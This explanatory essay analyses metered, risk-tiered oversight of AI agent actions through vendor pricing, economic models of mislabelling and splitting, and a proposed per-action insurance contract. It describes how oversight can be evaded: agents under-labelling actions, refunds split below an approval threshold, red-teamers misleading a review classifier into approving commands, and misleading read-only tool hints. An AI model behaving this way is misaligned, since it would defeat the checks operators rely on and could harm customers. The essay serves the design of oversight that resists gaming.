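# Whether charging for AI agent oversight by risk tier distorts how risk is classified

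## How agent actions get risk labels, and who pays for the checking

An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools that let it carry out a task in several steps. Some steps, such as sending a payment, deleting a database record or emailing a customer, change things outside the agent. Companies that run agents often sort these steps by risk and check the riskier ones more closely. When the cost of checking depends on the risk label, whoever sets the label may have an incentive to set it low. The strength of that incentive depends partly on who sets the label and who pays for the checking.

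Customer refunds are a common example. In AWS's *Getting started with Policy in AgentCore*, a tutorial from Amazon's cloud division, an agent can call a refund tool, and a rule between the two allows refunds below $1,000 and blocks the rest. An operator can also send large refunds to a person instead of blocking them. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* lists large refunds among the actions that should trigger human oversight until there is more confidence in the agent. Cheqpoint's *Human oversight for AI agents*, the sales page of an approval service, describes a £400 refund that was held for a reviewer, who recognised it as fraudulent and declined it. With this kind of review, small refunds pass at almost no cost, while large ones take up a reviewer's paid time.

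Each refund is an *action*, meaning one step that an agent takes through a tool and that can change something outside the agent. The retailer, which deploys the agent and pays to run it, is the *operator*. "Below $1,000" and "$1,000 or more" are two *risk tiers*, ordered classes of action, each with its own level of checking. *Metered oversight* is checking that someone pays for per action, at a price that rises with the tier. A *tariff* is the rule that turns an action's size or tier into a charge.

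Published schemes tend to have three tiers but disagree about what belongs in each. OpenAI's guide tells operators to rate each tool low, medium or high according to whether it can write as well as read, whether its effects are reversible, what permissions it needs and how much money is at stake. Emilia Protocol's *Agent Governance Pack* rates all financial transactions high, so a £5 refund would need a named person's sign-off, whereas the AWS rule would allow it without one. DataRobot's *How much guardrail does your AI agent need?* bases the tier mostly on what an agent can do, and says companies don't need a universal taxonomy. A label can therefore be wrong only relative to a particular operator's rules.

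### Who sets the label

The labeller can be the agent itself, as in the open-source coding agent OpenHands. Olympus Cloud's *Authenticated API* illustrates how this can work with a request for human approval of a stock adjustment, worth $2,500 across 45 items, in which the requesting side has already filled in the risk level. An agent has no budget, so it never bears the charge, and any motive to choose a low label has to come from its training or its instructions. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, an OpenAI report on its coding agent Codex, find such a motive in the ordinary goal of finishing the task, which creates pressure to treat an approval step as another obstacle. An operator that tells its agent to save money would add another motive.

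Tool authors also assign risk labels. The Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting agents to tools, lets them attach four yes-or-no hints to a tool: whether it only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it reaches outside systems. The client, which is the program that runs the agent, may then skip confirmation for a read-only tool. The author is not charged for that confirmation, but a tool that interrupts people less may well attract more users. Model Context Protocol (2026) warns that a server can label its tool read-only and delete files anyway, and the standard requires clients to distrust hints unless they come from a trusted server. It also treats a tool without hints as destructive, so an author who wants the lighter check must explicitly label the tool as lower-risk, and a false label leaves a record. This protection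 is uneven in practice because many servers provide no hints and clients differ in how strictly they apply the cautious defaults.

When an operator rates its own tools, as OpenAI's guide recommends, the party setting the labels also pays for the checking, so every label set too low saves it money directly. But the operator loses money when a bad refund goes out, which gives it a reason not to set labels too low. That reason is weaker when the harm falls on someone else, such as a customer whose data leaks. DataRobot advises recording who approved the tier, on what grounds and with which controls, so that an auditor can later examine the decision.

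A separate classifier, usually a second model, can assign the risk labels. Codex works mostly inside a sandbox, a closed-off area where its commands can do limited harm, and under the Auto-review setting a second model judges each request to act outside it. In an illustrative snapshot of use inside OpenAI, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewing model, which approved 713 and denied 7. The classifier isn't charged for oversight and, as Trębacz and colleagues point out, has a narrower job than the agent. But it depends on what the agent submits, and their red-teamers, testers who play the attacker, found cases in which they could mislead it into approving commands. A vendor that ran the classifier and collected more for higher tiers would also gain from *over-labelling*, giving an action a higher tier than the rules call for.

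The last possible labeller is a fixed rule, such as the $1,000 limit. A rule has no incentives of its own, but people write it. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), security, compliance and operations teams can set such rules without changing the agent's code. If the reviewers' wages come out of another department's budget, those teams save nothing by raising the limit, though the operator as a whole still saves money. The agent can also influence the label, because it chooses the amount it submits.

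### What a check costs

The cheapest check is a rule that software evaluates. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Pricing* lists a price of $0.000025 per authorisation request, so checking a purchasing agent's 500,000 monthly tool calls costs $12.50.

Using a model to check actions costs more because the model's reading is billed. In AWS's price example, a model that grades whole conversations costs $45.75 for 15,000 of them, or about 0.3 cents each, and $36 of that pays for the text it reads. Grading a conversation for quality differs from approving a single action, so the figure gives only an order of magnitude. Who pays for the checking varies. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to count its classifier's work as ordinary usage. *Claude Code Auto Mode* reports that this extra charge ended in September 2026. On OpenAI's forum, a customer who had noticed heavy use by the Codex reviewer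 asked whether it counted against paid limits and how to turn it off (*What triggers codex-auto-review, why is its usage so high*).

Human review is the most expensive kind of check. Cheqpoint advertises an average decision time of under 30 seconds, though this is a seller's figure and describes quick cases. At an assumed $30 an hour, 30 seconds of a reviewer's time costs 25 cents, ten thousand times the AWS fee for a rule check. Cheqpoint's own fee adds about 5 cents per request if the customer uses the full monthly allowance. The agent also has to wait for the decision, and a customer may have to wait too.

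A governance vendor can also charge a fee for each action that passes through its system, and an insurer can add a premium or reserve for each action. The operator pays in nearly every case, no matter who set the label.

### What vendors charge today

Flat fees are the norm. AWS charges the same for authorising a $5 refund as for a $900 one. ASCEND's *Pricing & Plans* counts a risk assessment, an approval request and a policy check as one action each, at one price. Spud, which sells sales software with a gateway for outside agents, charges one "governance credit" per policy evaluation. RunAgents meters agents' calls to registered tools and includes approvals in every plan.

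Other vendors do not charge for each action they check. Governance SDK charges per registered agent, and SAWP's *Pricing* lists a monthly subscription based on capacity. Microsoft (2026) released Agent 365, its control panel for agents, on 1 May 2026 and charges for it per human user. Licensing School's *Agent 365 GA announcement* (2026) explains that one licence covers all agents acting for that user. IBM's *watsonx.governance purchasing options* describes packages that include a set number of AI use cases and a set number of evaluations.

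| Vendor | Unit of charge | Published price |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | Authorisation request | $0.000025 |
| ASCEND | Action beyond the plan's allowance | $0.05 or $0.002, depending on the plan |
| Spud | Policy evaluation | £0.05–0.10 |
| Cheqpoint | Plan with 1,000 approval requests a month | $49 a month |
| Governance SDK | Registered agent | $12 a month |
| Microsoft Agent 365 | Human user | $15 a month |
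| SAWP | Subscription by capacity | $500 or $2,000 a month |
| IBM | 5 use cases and 12,000 evaluations | from $42,000 |

None of these vendors publishes a price that rises with the risk label of an individual action. Hootleash's *Pricing* comes closest, announcing subscriptions in four risk tiers, from email routing to autonomous financial trading. It assigns tiers by type of use, however, and the company has neither launched nor published list prices. Lyzr bills safety checks and evaluation runs according to effort, so a risky action would cost more only if it triggered more of them. Several of these vendors are small and new, and their price pages don't show how many customers pay for the services. Salesforce prices its agents per action, and Microsoft charged a cent per message in 2025, but both fees are for running the agent, not for checking it.

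Metered oversight rarely appears on a vendor's invoice, but it is still a cost to the operator because the risk label decides which actions go to a person. A flat fee per action gives nobody a reason to pick a lower tier, though it does reward sending fewer actions through the meter. A lower label saves money when it means a rule check instead of a human reviewer. In the refund case, that saves about 25 cents per refund and avoids the delay. The saving is trivial next to a single $2,000 refund, but it comes to $2,500 a month over 10,000 such refunds.

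### How an operator can respond

An operator or its agent can make a *real response* to such a charge by taking fewer risky actions or replacing them with safer ones. The Codex snapshot shows similar behavior, though denials prompted it rather than a price. After four of the seven denials, the agent continued by a safer route, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

The label can also change while the action stays the same. *Under-labelling* means giving an action a lower risk tier than the rules require, such as by filing a deletion as a routine update.

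*Splitting* divides one action into several smaller ones that cost less in total. A $2,000 refund sent as $700, $700 and $600 passes the $1,000 rule three times, with $0.000075 in authorisation fees and no reviewer. AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* (2026) describes the same pattern in purchasing, where an agent places a series of orders that each stay under the approval threshold while nothing tracks the total. An agent that works through a task in small steps can do this by accident. Cedar, the language AWS customers use to write ordinary rules, cannot describe a sequence because it evaluates one request at a time, as InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) explains. AWS has since added rules that keep a running total, but they only partly close the gap. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, the history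 covers a single session, the calling side supplies the session's identifier, and a new session starts a new count.

*Bundling* is the reverse, combining several actions into one so that fewer charges apply. Flat fees per action encourage it. A script that changes 500 records in a single call incurs one fee, but the reviewer has 500 changes to judge at once.

Finally, users can move work to where it isn't billed. Under RunAgents' terms, a call to an unregistered tool adds nothing to the bill. The best evidence that users of agents do move comes from Trębacz and colleagues, and it concerns interruptions, not fees. Frequent approval requests drove some Codex users to a mode in which the sandbox enforces no limits. A sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had given standing permission to every command beginning with "python", which covers almost anything a program can do. Trębacz and colleagues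 do not report how many users switched modes. Their users were also avoiding lost time, and a charge of a few cents to an employer's account might influence the same people much less.

Only the real response reduces risk. With the others, the agent still pays out the same money or changes the same records, but with less checking or none, so an operator that responds to a tariff by under-labelling ends up with less protection than if checking had been free. Even a real response can go too far, if an agent starts refusing large refunds that customers are entitled to.

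Counting labels will not tell these responses apart. Suppose a retailer's agent issues 1,000 refunds a month, 900 of $100 and 100 of $2,000, for $290,000 in all. The retailer starts charging the responsible department for each high-tier review, and the next month's log shows 60 high-tier labels where there had been 100. At least five things could have happened:

| What happened | High-tier labels | Actions in the log | Refunds in the accounts |
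|---|---|---|---|
| The agent did not issue 40 of the large refunds | 60 | 960 | $210,000 |
| 40 large refunds got a low label | 60 | 1,000 | $290,000 |
| The agent split 40 large refunds into three each | 60 | 1,080 | $290,000 |
| The agent paid 80 large refunds in pairs | 60 | 960 | $290,000 |
| 40 large refunds went out by an unmetered route | 60 | 960 | $290,000 |

A rise in the number of logged actions suggests splitting. The real response, bundling and the unmetered route all leave 960 actions, so distinguishing the real response from the other two requires company accounts that cover every route by which money can leave. Someone with no stake in the charge can detect under-labelling by relabelling a sample of the actions. Even if refunds did fall by $80,000, the charge may not be the cause, since there may have been fewer faulty goods that month. Attributing the fall to the charge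 requires a comparison with similar departments or operators that did not face one.

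## What economic theory predicts about mislabelling and splitting

Under-labelling an agent's action resembles under-declaring income on a tax return. The person filling in the form saves a known sum and risks a penalty if someone checks. Economists have modelled tax evasion since the early 1970s, and their main result also applies to risk labels. Splitting has to be modelled separately because it can lower the charge without any false label.

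### When a false label pays

The standard model of tax evasion comes from a 1972 paper by Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo. As Sandmo restates it in *An Evasive Topic*, a taxpayer owes tax at rate *t* on declared income. The tax office discovers undeclared income with probability *p* and charges a higher rate θ on it. Hiding a dollar saves *t* for certain and costs *p*θ on average, so hiding at least some income pays whenever *t* > *p*θ. The taxpayer's risk aversion does not change this condition, only how much income they hide.

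The same subtraction works for a risk label. An honest label costs the high fee. A false one costs the low fee, plus the penalty if a later check finds it, plus whatever the labeller loses by lying. Under-labelling therefore pays when

fee gap > detection probability × penalty + cost of lying

Suppose a low-tier action costs $0.10 and a high-tier action costs $5.00, a gap of $4.90. If later checks catch 1% of false labels and lying itself costs nothing, the penalty for each false label caught must exceed $490 for honesty to be cheaper. This penalty includes back payment of the $4.90, just as θ includes the ordinary tax. The threshold falls to $49 if checks catch 10% of false labels, and to $9.80 if they catch 50%.

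The simple condition predicts far more cheating than tax offices seem to face. *Why Do People Pay Taxes?* (Dhami and al-Nowaihi, 2007) puts realistic audit probabilities at 1–3% and fines at 0.5 to 2 times the evaded tax, on top of the tax itself. Each pound of evaded tax then brings an expected return of 91 to 98.5 pence, so almost everyone should cheat. One of Sandmo's explanations for why fewer people do is a "conscience tax", the discomfort of filing a false return, which is the cost of lying in the condition above. If the discomfort of applying a false label is equivalent to losing $1, the penalty needed at 1% detection falls from $490 to $390. Experiments would be needed to show whether an AI agent behaves as if it felt such discomfort.

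Sandmo also points out that taxpayers respond to the detection probability they believe in, which may be well above the true one, and that a false wage figure is almost certain to come to light because employers report wages directly. Some agent actions are also recorded by a second party. A payment processor, for example, has a record of how large a refund was, whatever the agent wrote. A deletion filed as a routine update is harder to catch, because someone has to read the database log and judge whether the change amounted to a deletion. Operators also disagree about what belongs in each tier, so a labeller can contest a finding of mislabelling. If half of such disputes end in the labeller's favour, the $490 becomes $980.

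Mislabelling can be easier to deter when an agent does it, because an agent that follows a bad labelling rule will mislabel every action of the same kind, and the false labels may all remain in the log. Suppose there are 100 such labels, each with a 1% chance of being checked, and a checker who finds one false label penalises the other 99 as well. The chance of finding at least one is 63%, so a penalty of $7.73 per label is enough to make mislabelling all 100 actions unprofitable.

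### When splitting or bundling pays

Sandmo separates tax evasion, which is illegal and hidden, from avoidance, which works openly within the rules. Splitting an action is closer to avoidance because each part can carry the correct label for its size. A penalty for false labels therefore doesn't stop splitting unless the rules also forbid it.

If the charge on an action of size *x* is *f*(*x*), splitting an action of size *x* + *y* into parts of size *x* and *y* lowers the bill when *f*(*x*) + *f*(*y*) is less than *f*(*x* + *y*). When the sum is greater, bundling the two parts into one action lowers the bill instead.

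Take the two fees from before and a threshold of $100, so that a refund of $100 or less costs $0.10 to check and a larger one costs $5.00. A $500 refund costs $5.00 whole and $0.50 as five refunds of $100. The split saves $4.50 and requires four extra actions, so it pays if each of those costs the operator less than $1.125. The extra cost includes computing, any payment-processing fee and the irritation of a customer who receives five refunds. Computing alone probably costs much less than that. The temptation is greatest just above the threshold and disappears at $5,000:

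| Refund | Parts needed | Fees if split | Saving | Highest cost per extra action at which splitting pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | 2 | $0.20 | $4.80 | $4.80 |
| $500 | 5 | $0.50 | $4.50 | $1.125 |
| $2,000 | 20 | $2.00 | $3.00 | $0.16 |
| $5,000 | 50 | $5.00 | $0 | none |

The same tariff makes bundling cheaper in other cases. Checking two $200 refunds to the same customer costs $10.00 if they are submitted separately and $5.00 if they are combined into one $400 refund. At a flat fee of $0.10 per action, changing 500 records with one script instead of one at a time saves $49.90.

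Among tariffs that never fall as size rises, only one proportional to size removes both the incentive to split actions and the incentive to combine them. If *f*(*x*) is the charge for an action of size *x*, removing both incentives requires *f*(*x*) + *f*(*y*) = *f*(*x* + *y*) for every pair of sizes. A $2 action must then cost twice as much to check as a $1 action, and a 50-cent action half as much. The same reasoning makes the charge proportional for every fraction of a dollar. Any other amount, such as √2 dollars, lies between two fractions that can be as close together as we like. Since the tariff never falls, the charge for that amount lies between the charges for those fractions, so it must be proportional too. Therefore *f*(*x*) = *cx*, where *c* is the price per dollar. At 1%, a $500 refund costs $5 to check, whether it is issued whole or in five equal parts. A tariff with a fixed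 fee in each tier can't have this property.

Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*, proved a version of this result for the sale of AI text. Providers charge per token, which is a word or piece of a word, and the same text can be divided into tokens in different ways. "Damascus" might be two tokens or four, and the customer cannot see which the model produced. The provider collects the fee, so it gains by splitting, whereas an operator that pays a flat fee gains by bundling. If the bill adds up a price for each token, only a tariff linear in the number of characters removes the provider's gain. In tests on a small open model, an algorithm that reported only plausible ways of dividing the text raised the bill by up to 11.2% under the loosest of three standards of plausibility and by 0.28% under the strictest.

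The proportional tariff also has drawbacks. Artola Velasco and colleagues note that charging by the character does not stop a provider from making the text longer. Similarly, a proportional fee for oversight does not stop an operator from understating an action's size. The price also no longer matches the cost of the service. With a target margin of 20%, the small model's provider would have lost money on about 8% of outputs. A reviewer may need as long for a $200 refund as for a $2,000 one, but the fee for the second would be ten times higher. Many actions also have no obvious size. An operator could charge per recipient for emails and per record for deletions, much as the theorem allows each character its own price, but someone still has to decide how many emails equal one deletion.

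### When harm grows faster than size

A proportional charge matches the risk only if harm is also proportional to size, and often it isn't. Losing a whole table of customer records can stop a business, while losing one record is a nuisance. Suppose harm grows with the square of a refund's size, and the designer sets the fee to match, at $5.00 for a $500 refund and $0.20 for a $100 refund. Splitting a $500 refund into five of $100 then cuts the total fee from $5.00 to $1.00.

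Whether that saving is a fault depends on whether splitting reduces the harm. If someone can stop the series after the first bad refund, five small refunds are safer than one large one, and the lower charge is correct. If all five refunds contain the same mistake and the customer keeps the $500, the harm is unchanged but the charge has fallen by 80%. A tariff that prices each action separately charges the same in both cases. Charging on the running total would remove the gain from splitting, if someone can determine which actions belong together.

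Bank regulators have faced the same difficulty with the capital that banks must hold against losses. Artzner and co-authors argued in 1999 that a capital rule should be *subadditive*, meaning that the requirement for two businesses together never exceeds the sum of their separate requirements. Otherwise a bank could lower its requirement by splitting into two companies. The industry's usual measure, value at risk, is not always subadditive. It is the loss that a portfolio stays within at a chosen probability, such as 95%. At that level, a loan with a 4% chance of losing $100 has a value at risk of zero, because it loses nothing 96% of the time. Two such loans, if independent, have a 7.8% chance of at least one loss, so their combined value at risk is $100.

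The Basel Committee, which sets international bank rules, replaced value at risk with a subadditive measure in its 2016 rules for market risk, as Rau-Bredow recounts in *Bigger Is Not Always Safer* (2019). But the paper disputes the idea behind subadditivity, that a merger never creates extra risk. A merger can, for example, increase the payouts that a deposit insurance scheme has to make. In such a case, a subadditive rule would remove the reason to split but undercharge the merged bank. The designer of an oversight tariff has much the same choice between removing the reason to split and charging fully for combined risk. The choice is harder for agents because the losses of separate businesses partly offset one another, while an agent's errors may all come from a single flaw in the model.

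### Random audits and paid inspection

A designer who can't find a tariff without these gaps can pay to check labels afterwards. Mookherjee and Png (1989), in *Optimal Auditing, Insurance, and Redistribution*, study a tax authority that can pay for an audit to learn a person's true income. In very general circumstances, the authority does best to audit some reports at random and reward the people it finds truthful. Mookherjee and Png apply the same analysis to insurance claims.

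Rewarding honest labels helps when penalties are capped. Suppose the operator's contract caps penalties at $100 and audits cover 1% of actions. A false label then gains the operator $4.90 but carries an expected penalty of only $1.00. A $390 reward for each audited action with an honest high label is worth $3.90 on average, which makes up the difference. The rewards have to be funded, and they lower the effective price of the high tier from $5.00 to $1.10 for honest labellers.

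Without a cap on penalties, a designer might prefer to audit less and punish more. A penalty of $49,000 at a detection probability of 0.01% deters a risk-neutral labeller as well as $490 at 1%, with a hundredth of the audits. Saig, Garbuz and colleagues (2026) find a similar problem with rewards in *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation*. They model a customer paying an AI provider that might secretly use a cheaper model. The customer sees a rough signal of quality and can pay for a second, better evaluation. Payments can't be negative, so the incentive has to come from rewards. If the customer can commit to inspecting at random, and inspection is both needed and costly, no contract is best, because inspecting half as often and paying twice as much after an inspection is always cheaper. Repeating this change leads towards a tiny chance of an enormous payment, which no real customer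 could afford and even a slightly risk-averse provider would refuse.

Saig and colleagues prove that either of two restrictions ensures that a best contract exists. The first is that an inspection can never raise the payment. The second is that the customer cannot commit to an inspection rate in advance, so inspecting must be worth as much to the customer as not inspecting. The second restriction matters for audits of risk labels because an operator that announces 1% audits has a reason to skip them once labellers seem honest, and a labeller who expects this will stop being honest. Fallah and Jordan (2023), in *Contract Design With Safety Inspections*, describe an older solution by Jost, in which the principal, the party that hires and pays, either carries out the inspection or pays the agent what it would have cost, and so saves nothing by skipping it. Ezra and colleagues (2024), in *Contract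 Design Beyond Hidden-Actions*, let the principal inspect sets of actions together. Such checks would suit splitting, which cannot be detected from any single action.

The price of inspection also affects which work is worth checking. In an example from Saig and colleagues, good work is worth 2 to the customer and costs the provider 1, but verifying it costs the customer another 1, which uses up the whole gain. They also computed contracts from coding agents' results on software bugs, where a small set of tests could be followed by a larger one. As the price per test rose, the best contract changed from inspecting work that had passed every initial test, to inspecting work that had failed every one, to inspecting nothing.

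A fixed checking cost has a weaker effect. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) adds a fixed verification cost that the customer pays in every round, and finds that it affects whether the customer wants a contract at all but not the terms of the best contract. By the same reasoning, a flat oversight fee could discourage an operator from using an agent for small tasks.

These contract models concern hidden effort or a hidden choice of AI model, not a risk label. They also assume a party that responds to money. Operators do, but an agent has no budget of its own.

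### When penalties are too heavy

So far the labeller has known the right tier. Often the tier is unclear, and a heavy penalty then leads the labeller to choose the high tier too often. Suppose a labeller thinks a later check would put the action in the high tier with probability *q*. With no cost of lying, the high label is cheaper when *q* × detection probability × penalty exceeds the fee gap. With the $4.90 gap and 1% detection, a $980 penalty makes the labeller choose high whenever *q* is above 50%. A $4,900 penalty lowers the cut-off to 10%, and a $49,000 penalty lowers it to 1%. Nearly every action then goes to a human reviewer, who has less time for the ones that need review.

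*A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2006) models this problem for banks that must report suspected money laundering. A bank can pay to monitor a transaction, which gives it an imperfect signal of whether the transaction involves laundering. It then decides whether to file a report, which also costs money. The government sees only whether the bank filed a report and decides how hard to investigate. The government fines the bank if it proves laundering in a transaction the bank did not report, but does not fine it for reporting an innocent customer.

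If fines are very low, the bank neither monitors nor reports. If they are moderate, it monitors and reports only the suspicious transactions, which is the best outcome. If they are higher, it reports everything, so the government learns nothing from a report and prosecutes only the share of laundering it would with no reports. Society is then worse off than with no fines, because the bank still spends money on monitoring and paperwork.

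The middle range of fines, where the bank monitors transactions but does not report them all, exists only if reporting is expensive enough relative to monitoring. When a report costs almost nothing, any fine large enough to make the bank monitor also makes it report everything. If one transaction in ten is dirty and the bank's signal is right 80% of the time, the range exists only if monitoring costs at most 2.7 times as much as a report. Takáts therefore proposes a fee for each report. The government could return the money to the banking industry as a whole, so the fee would discourage excessive reporting without raising the industry's total costs.

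One argument for metered oversight is that a higher charge for the high tier, like Takáts's reporting fee, gives a cautious labeller a reason not to send every doubtful action to a reviewer. If high labels were free and missed ones brought a heavy fine, operators would naturally over-label. The analogy is imperfect because Takáts treats the bank as an honest informant who needs a reason to make an effort, whereas an operator that labels its own actions also gains from the low label. The tariff and penalty for such an operator have to prevent both over-labelling and under-labelling.

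The evidence on the banking model is mixed. Takáts found that American banks' reports grew by about 20,000 a year in 1997–2000 and by about 45,000 a year in 2001–2004, while money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. Fines rose steeply over the period, as the model would predict, but much else also changed after the attacks of September 2001. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019) used a comparison group in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*. They found that Italian banks filed more reports after inspections than they otherwise would have. The increase was not confined to low-quality reports, which suggests that firmer enforcement need not overwhelm the authorities with useless ones.

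### The case for charging for risk

The argument for a charge based on risk is that it makes operators account for harm to other people. Suppose sending a contractor a full customer file is worth $30 to an agent's operator, but carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of a leak that would cost the customers $50,000. The expected harm is $50. The operator will send the file if sending is free, but not if there is a $50 charge. It may instead send a shortened file worth $25, for which the expected harm, and so the charge, is $5. An operator who values the full file at $80 would still send it, and should, because the gain exceeds the expected harm.

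Whoever sets the charge needs to know only the harm an action causes, because the operator knows what the action is worth and can decide whether to pay. A ban would stop the $80 use as well as the $30 one. A charge also gives the operator a continuing reason to look for safer methods, even for actions the rules allow. Two 2026 proposals, *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* and *Insuring Every Action*, would put this kind of charge on each agent action that has outside effects.

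Liability for damage can have a similar effect after the event. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025) models a user who receives a recommendation from an AI system, can pay to double-check it, and then chooses between a safe activity and a risky one that may harm others. Making the user liable for the harm gives them exactly the right incentives for both checking the AI and choosing the activity. Making the developer liable distorts both choices, sometimes towards too little risk, because the user may avoid the AI altogether if they expect to check it badly and suffer reputational damage if it fails. But developer liability also gives the developer a reason to make the system more accurate. Once the model includes that effect, user liability is preferable only where getting the user to check is critical.

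These arguments support charging for harm, but metered oversight charges for review, which can have the opposite effect. Suppose an unchecked action carries an expected harm of $20, and a $5 review would reduce it to $2. With a charge equal to expected harm, the action costs the operator $20 unchecked and $7 reviewed, so the operator asks for the review. Under the tariff used above, the action costs $0.10 with the low label and $5.00 with the high one, so the operator would rather avoid the review. A review fee makes the operator count the reviewer's time as a cost of acting, which discourages risky actions of little value, but it doesn't reward the operator for the harm that the review prevents.

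The case for pricing also assumes that the charge follows the true risk. That requires a label from someone who neither pays nor collects the charge, or a measurement that the payer cannot alter. An operator that labels its own actions can attach a false label and accept the expected penalty. The most it will pay for a risky action is therefore the low-tier fee plus the expected penalty and any cost of lying. With a $0.10 low-tier fee, a $100 penalty, a 1% chance of detection and no cost of lying, that comes to $1.10. Raising the high-tier fee from $5 to $50 would not stop any risky actions, but it would make each false label more profitable. Liability avoids this ceiling because it depends on actual harm rather than the label. However, it works only if the victim can trace the harm to the operator and the operator can pay.

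## Insurance contracts designed to charge agents per action

An insurer could prevent operators from choosing their own risk labels by classifying each action by the tool that performs it. It could also remove the gain from splitting by charging on a running total. Hao-Hsuan Chen, an insurance researcher at National Chengchi University in Taiwan, proposes such a contract in three working papers. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* supplies the mathematics, and *Insuring Every Action* describes and tests a working version. *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) examines how an operator could cheat and adds clauses to prevent it. The contract is still a design, and Chen leaves trials on a commercial platform to later work.

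### How the contract works

The contract covers actions that the agent cannot undo by itself, quickly and cheaply. The agent's internal reasoning costs nothing.

A program called a gate stands between the agent and its tools and sorts each action into one of seven classes. It reads the class from the tool's technical specification, which records whether the tool moves money, binds an outside party or overwrites data. The agent's description of the action does not affect the class. If an action fits several classes, an outside commitment takes priority over a payment, and a payment over a change to data. A bank transfer that also notifies the supplier therefore counts as an outside commitment.

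Each class has a *safe default*, a milder action that serves the same purpose:

| Class | Example | Safe default |
|---|---|---|
| Read only | Viewing an order | The action itself |
| Addition to data | Adding a row to a table | The action itself |
| Small payment | A coupon within a set cap | The action itself |
| Reversible change | Updating an address | Record what would change |
| Destructive change | Deleting a table | Log the proposal |
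| Large payment | A refund above the cap | Draft it for a person to approve |
| Outside commitment | Emailing a customer | Hand it to a person |

The charge for an action is its risk minus the risk of its safe default, or zero if that is negative. Actions in the first three classes are free because each is its own safe default. For the rest, the foundations paper suggests a measure of risk that gives extra weight to large losses. If *L* is the loss and γ is a chosen degree of caution, the risk is (1/γ) ln E[e^(γL)], where E is the average over possible outcomes. Suppose a refund has a 1% chance of losing $1,000 and its safe default loses nothing. The expected loss is $10, but with γ = 0.001 the charge is $17.04.

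Unlike metered oversight, the contract charges for actions taken without review, so drafting a large refund for a person to approve incurs no charge. The operator still has to pay the reviewer's wages, which leaves it some incentive to label actions as low-risk.

The operator starts with a *reserve budget*. Before each action, the gate estimates the charge, adds a safety margin and checks whether the result fits within the remaining budget. If so, the gate allows the action and deducts the full estimate, even if nothing later goes wrong. Otherwise, it carries out the safe default or passes the action to a person. If there is a 95% chance that every estimate is at least as high as the true charge, there is at least a 95% chance that the true charges on all the actions performed total no more than the starting budget, because the gate never deducts more than the budget holds.

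### Why splitting gains nothing

A running total can remove the gain from splitting and bundling even when the charge isn't proportional to size. The contract keeps a total *E* of *exposure*, such as the amount refunded to a customer this month, and a function Φ that gives the charge due on any total, with Φ(0) = 0. An action that raises the total from *E* to *E* + *x* then costs

Φ(*E* + *x*) − Φ(*E*)

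Suppose three actions take the total from *E*₀ to *E*₁, then to *E*₂, then to *E*₃. Together they cost

[Φ(*E*₁) − Φ(*E*₀)] + [Φ(*E*₂) − Φ(*E*₁)] + [Φ(*E*₃) − Φ(*E*₂)]

Φ(*E*₁) and Φ(*E*₂) each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel and leave Φ(*E*₃) − Φ(*E*₀). The same cancellation works for any number of actions. The bill depends only on the starting and ending totals, so the operator can't lower it by splitting or bundling actions.

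In the earlier example, where harm grows with the square of a refund's size, splitting a $500 refund into five cut the charge from $5.00 to $1.00. If the charge is instead based on the running total, the five refunds cost $0.20, $0.60, $1.00, $1.40 and $1.80, for a total of $5.00. If someone spots a mistake after the first refund and stops the others, the operator pays only $0.20, which is reasonable because the other $400 never went out.

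The result applies within an *underwriting boundary*, the group of actions that share a running total. A boundary might cover one company's dollar refunds over a rolling month. The foundations paper states that the result does not stop an operator from moving actions into another boundary, for example by opening new sessions or using related companies. AWS's running totals have a similar limitation.

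The total also has to reflect everything about past actions that affects the expected loss. Ten $50 refunds to one suspicious account may carry a very different risk from ten $50 refunds to ordinary customers, though both add up to $500. If the total doesn't reflect such differences, an operator may be able to lower its bill by changing the order or pattern of its actions.

### Five ways to game the contract

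Chen considers five ways in which an operator might lower its charges:

| Form of gaming | Clause meant to stop it |
|---|---|
| Splitting an action within one boundary | Charges depend on the running total |
| Choosing the safe default after seeing the charge | The contract fixes the defaults in advance |
| Spreading actions across sessions, related companies or relabelled categories | One total covers everything under common control |
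| Using a model whose unreadable output never gets priced | Each failure incurs a fee, and the gate reserves for the costliest plausible meaning |
| Declaring a reliable model but running a less reliable one | The operator pays a penalty if later checks reveal the mismatch |

The safe default has to be fixed because the charge is the difference between the action's risk and the default's. An operator that could choose a riskier default could lower its charge.

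In Chen's example of spreading actions, an operator splits $1,000 of refunds evenly across ten accounts. When the contract treats each account separately, the first $100 in each is free and every further dollar costs 50 cents, so the operator pays nothing. When the contract combines the accounts, it charges 50 cents on every dollar, so the operator pays $500.

The combined charge is higher than the $450 charge for a single $1,000 refund in one account, because the combined rate has no free allowance. This is expensive for an honest operator that issues many small refunds. A retailer that refunds $100 to each of 900 customers would pay nothing if every customer had a separate account, but $45,000 at the combined rate. The contract could allow one $100 allowance on the total and still meet Chen's mathematical condition that the combined charge be at least the sum of the separate ones, but this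 would save the retailer only $50.

A narrower boundary helps more. *Insuring Every Action* separately totals the payments to each customer of each merchant over a rolling period, so every customer keeps an allowance. But narrower boundaries also give an operator more places to spread a transaction, and a time limit lets the operator spread it over several periods.

The penalty for declaring the wrong model is calculated the same way as the penalty for a false risk label. Suppose the contract charges 50 cents per refunded dollar for a reliable model and 70 cents for a less reliable one. On $1,000 of refunds, a false declaration saves $200. If later checks detect it 30% of the time, the penalty must be at least $200/0.3, or about $667, to remove the gain. For a retailer with $290,000 of refunds, the minimum would be about $193,000.

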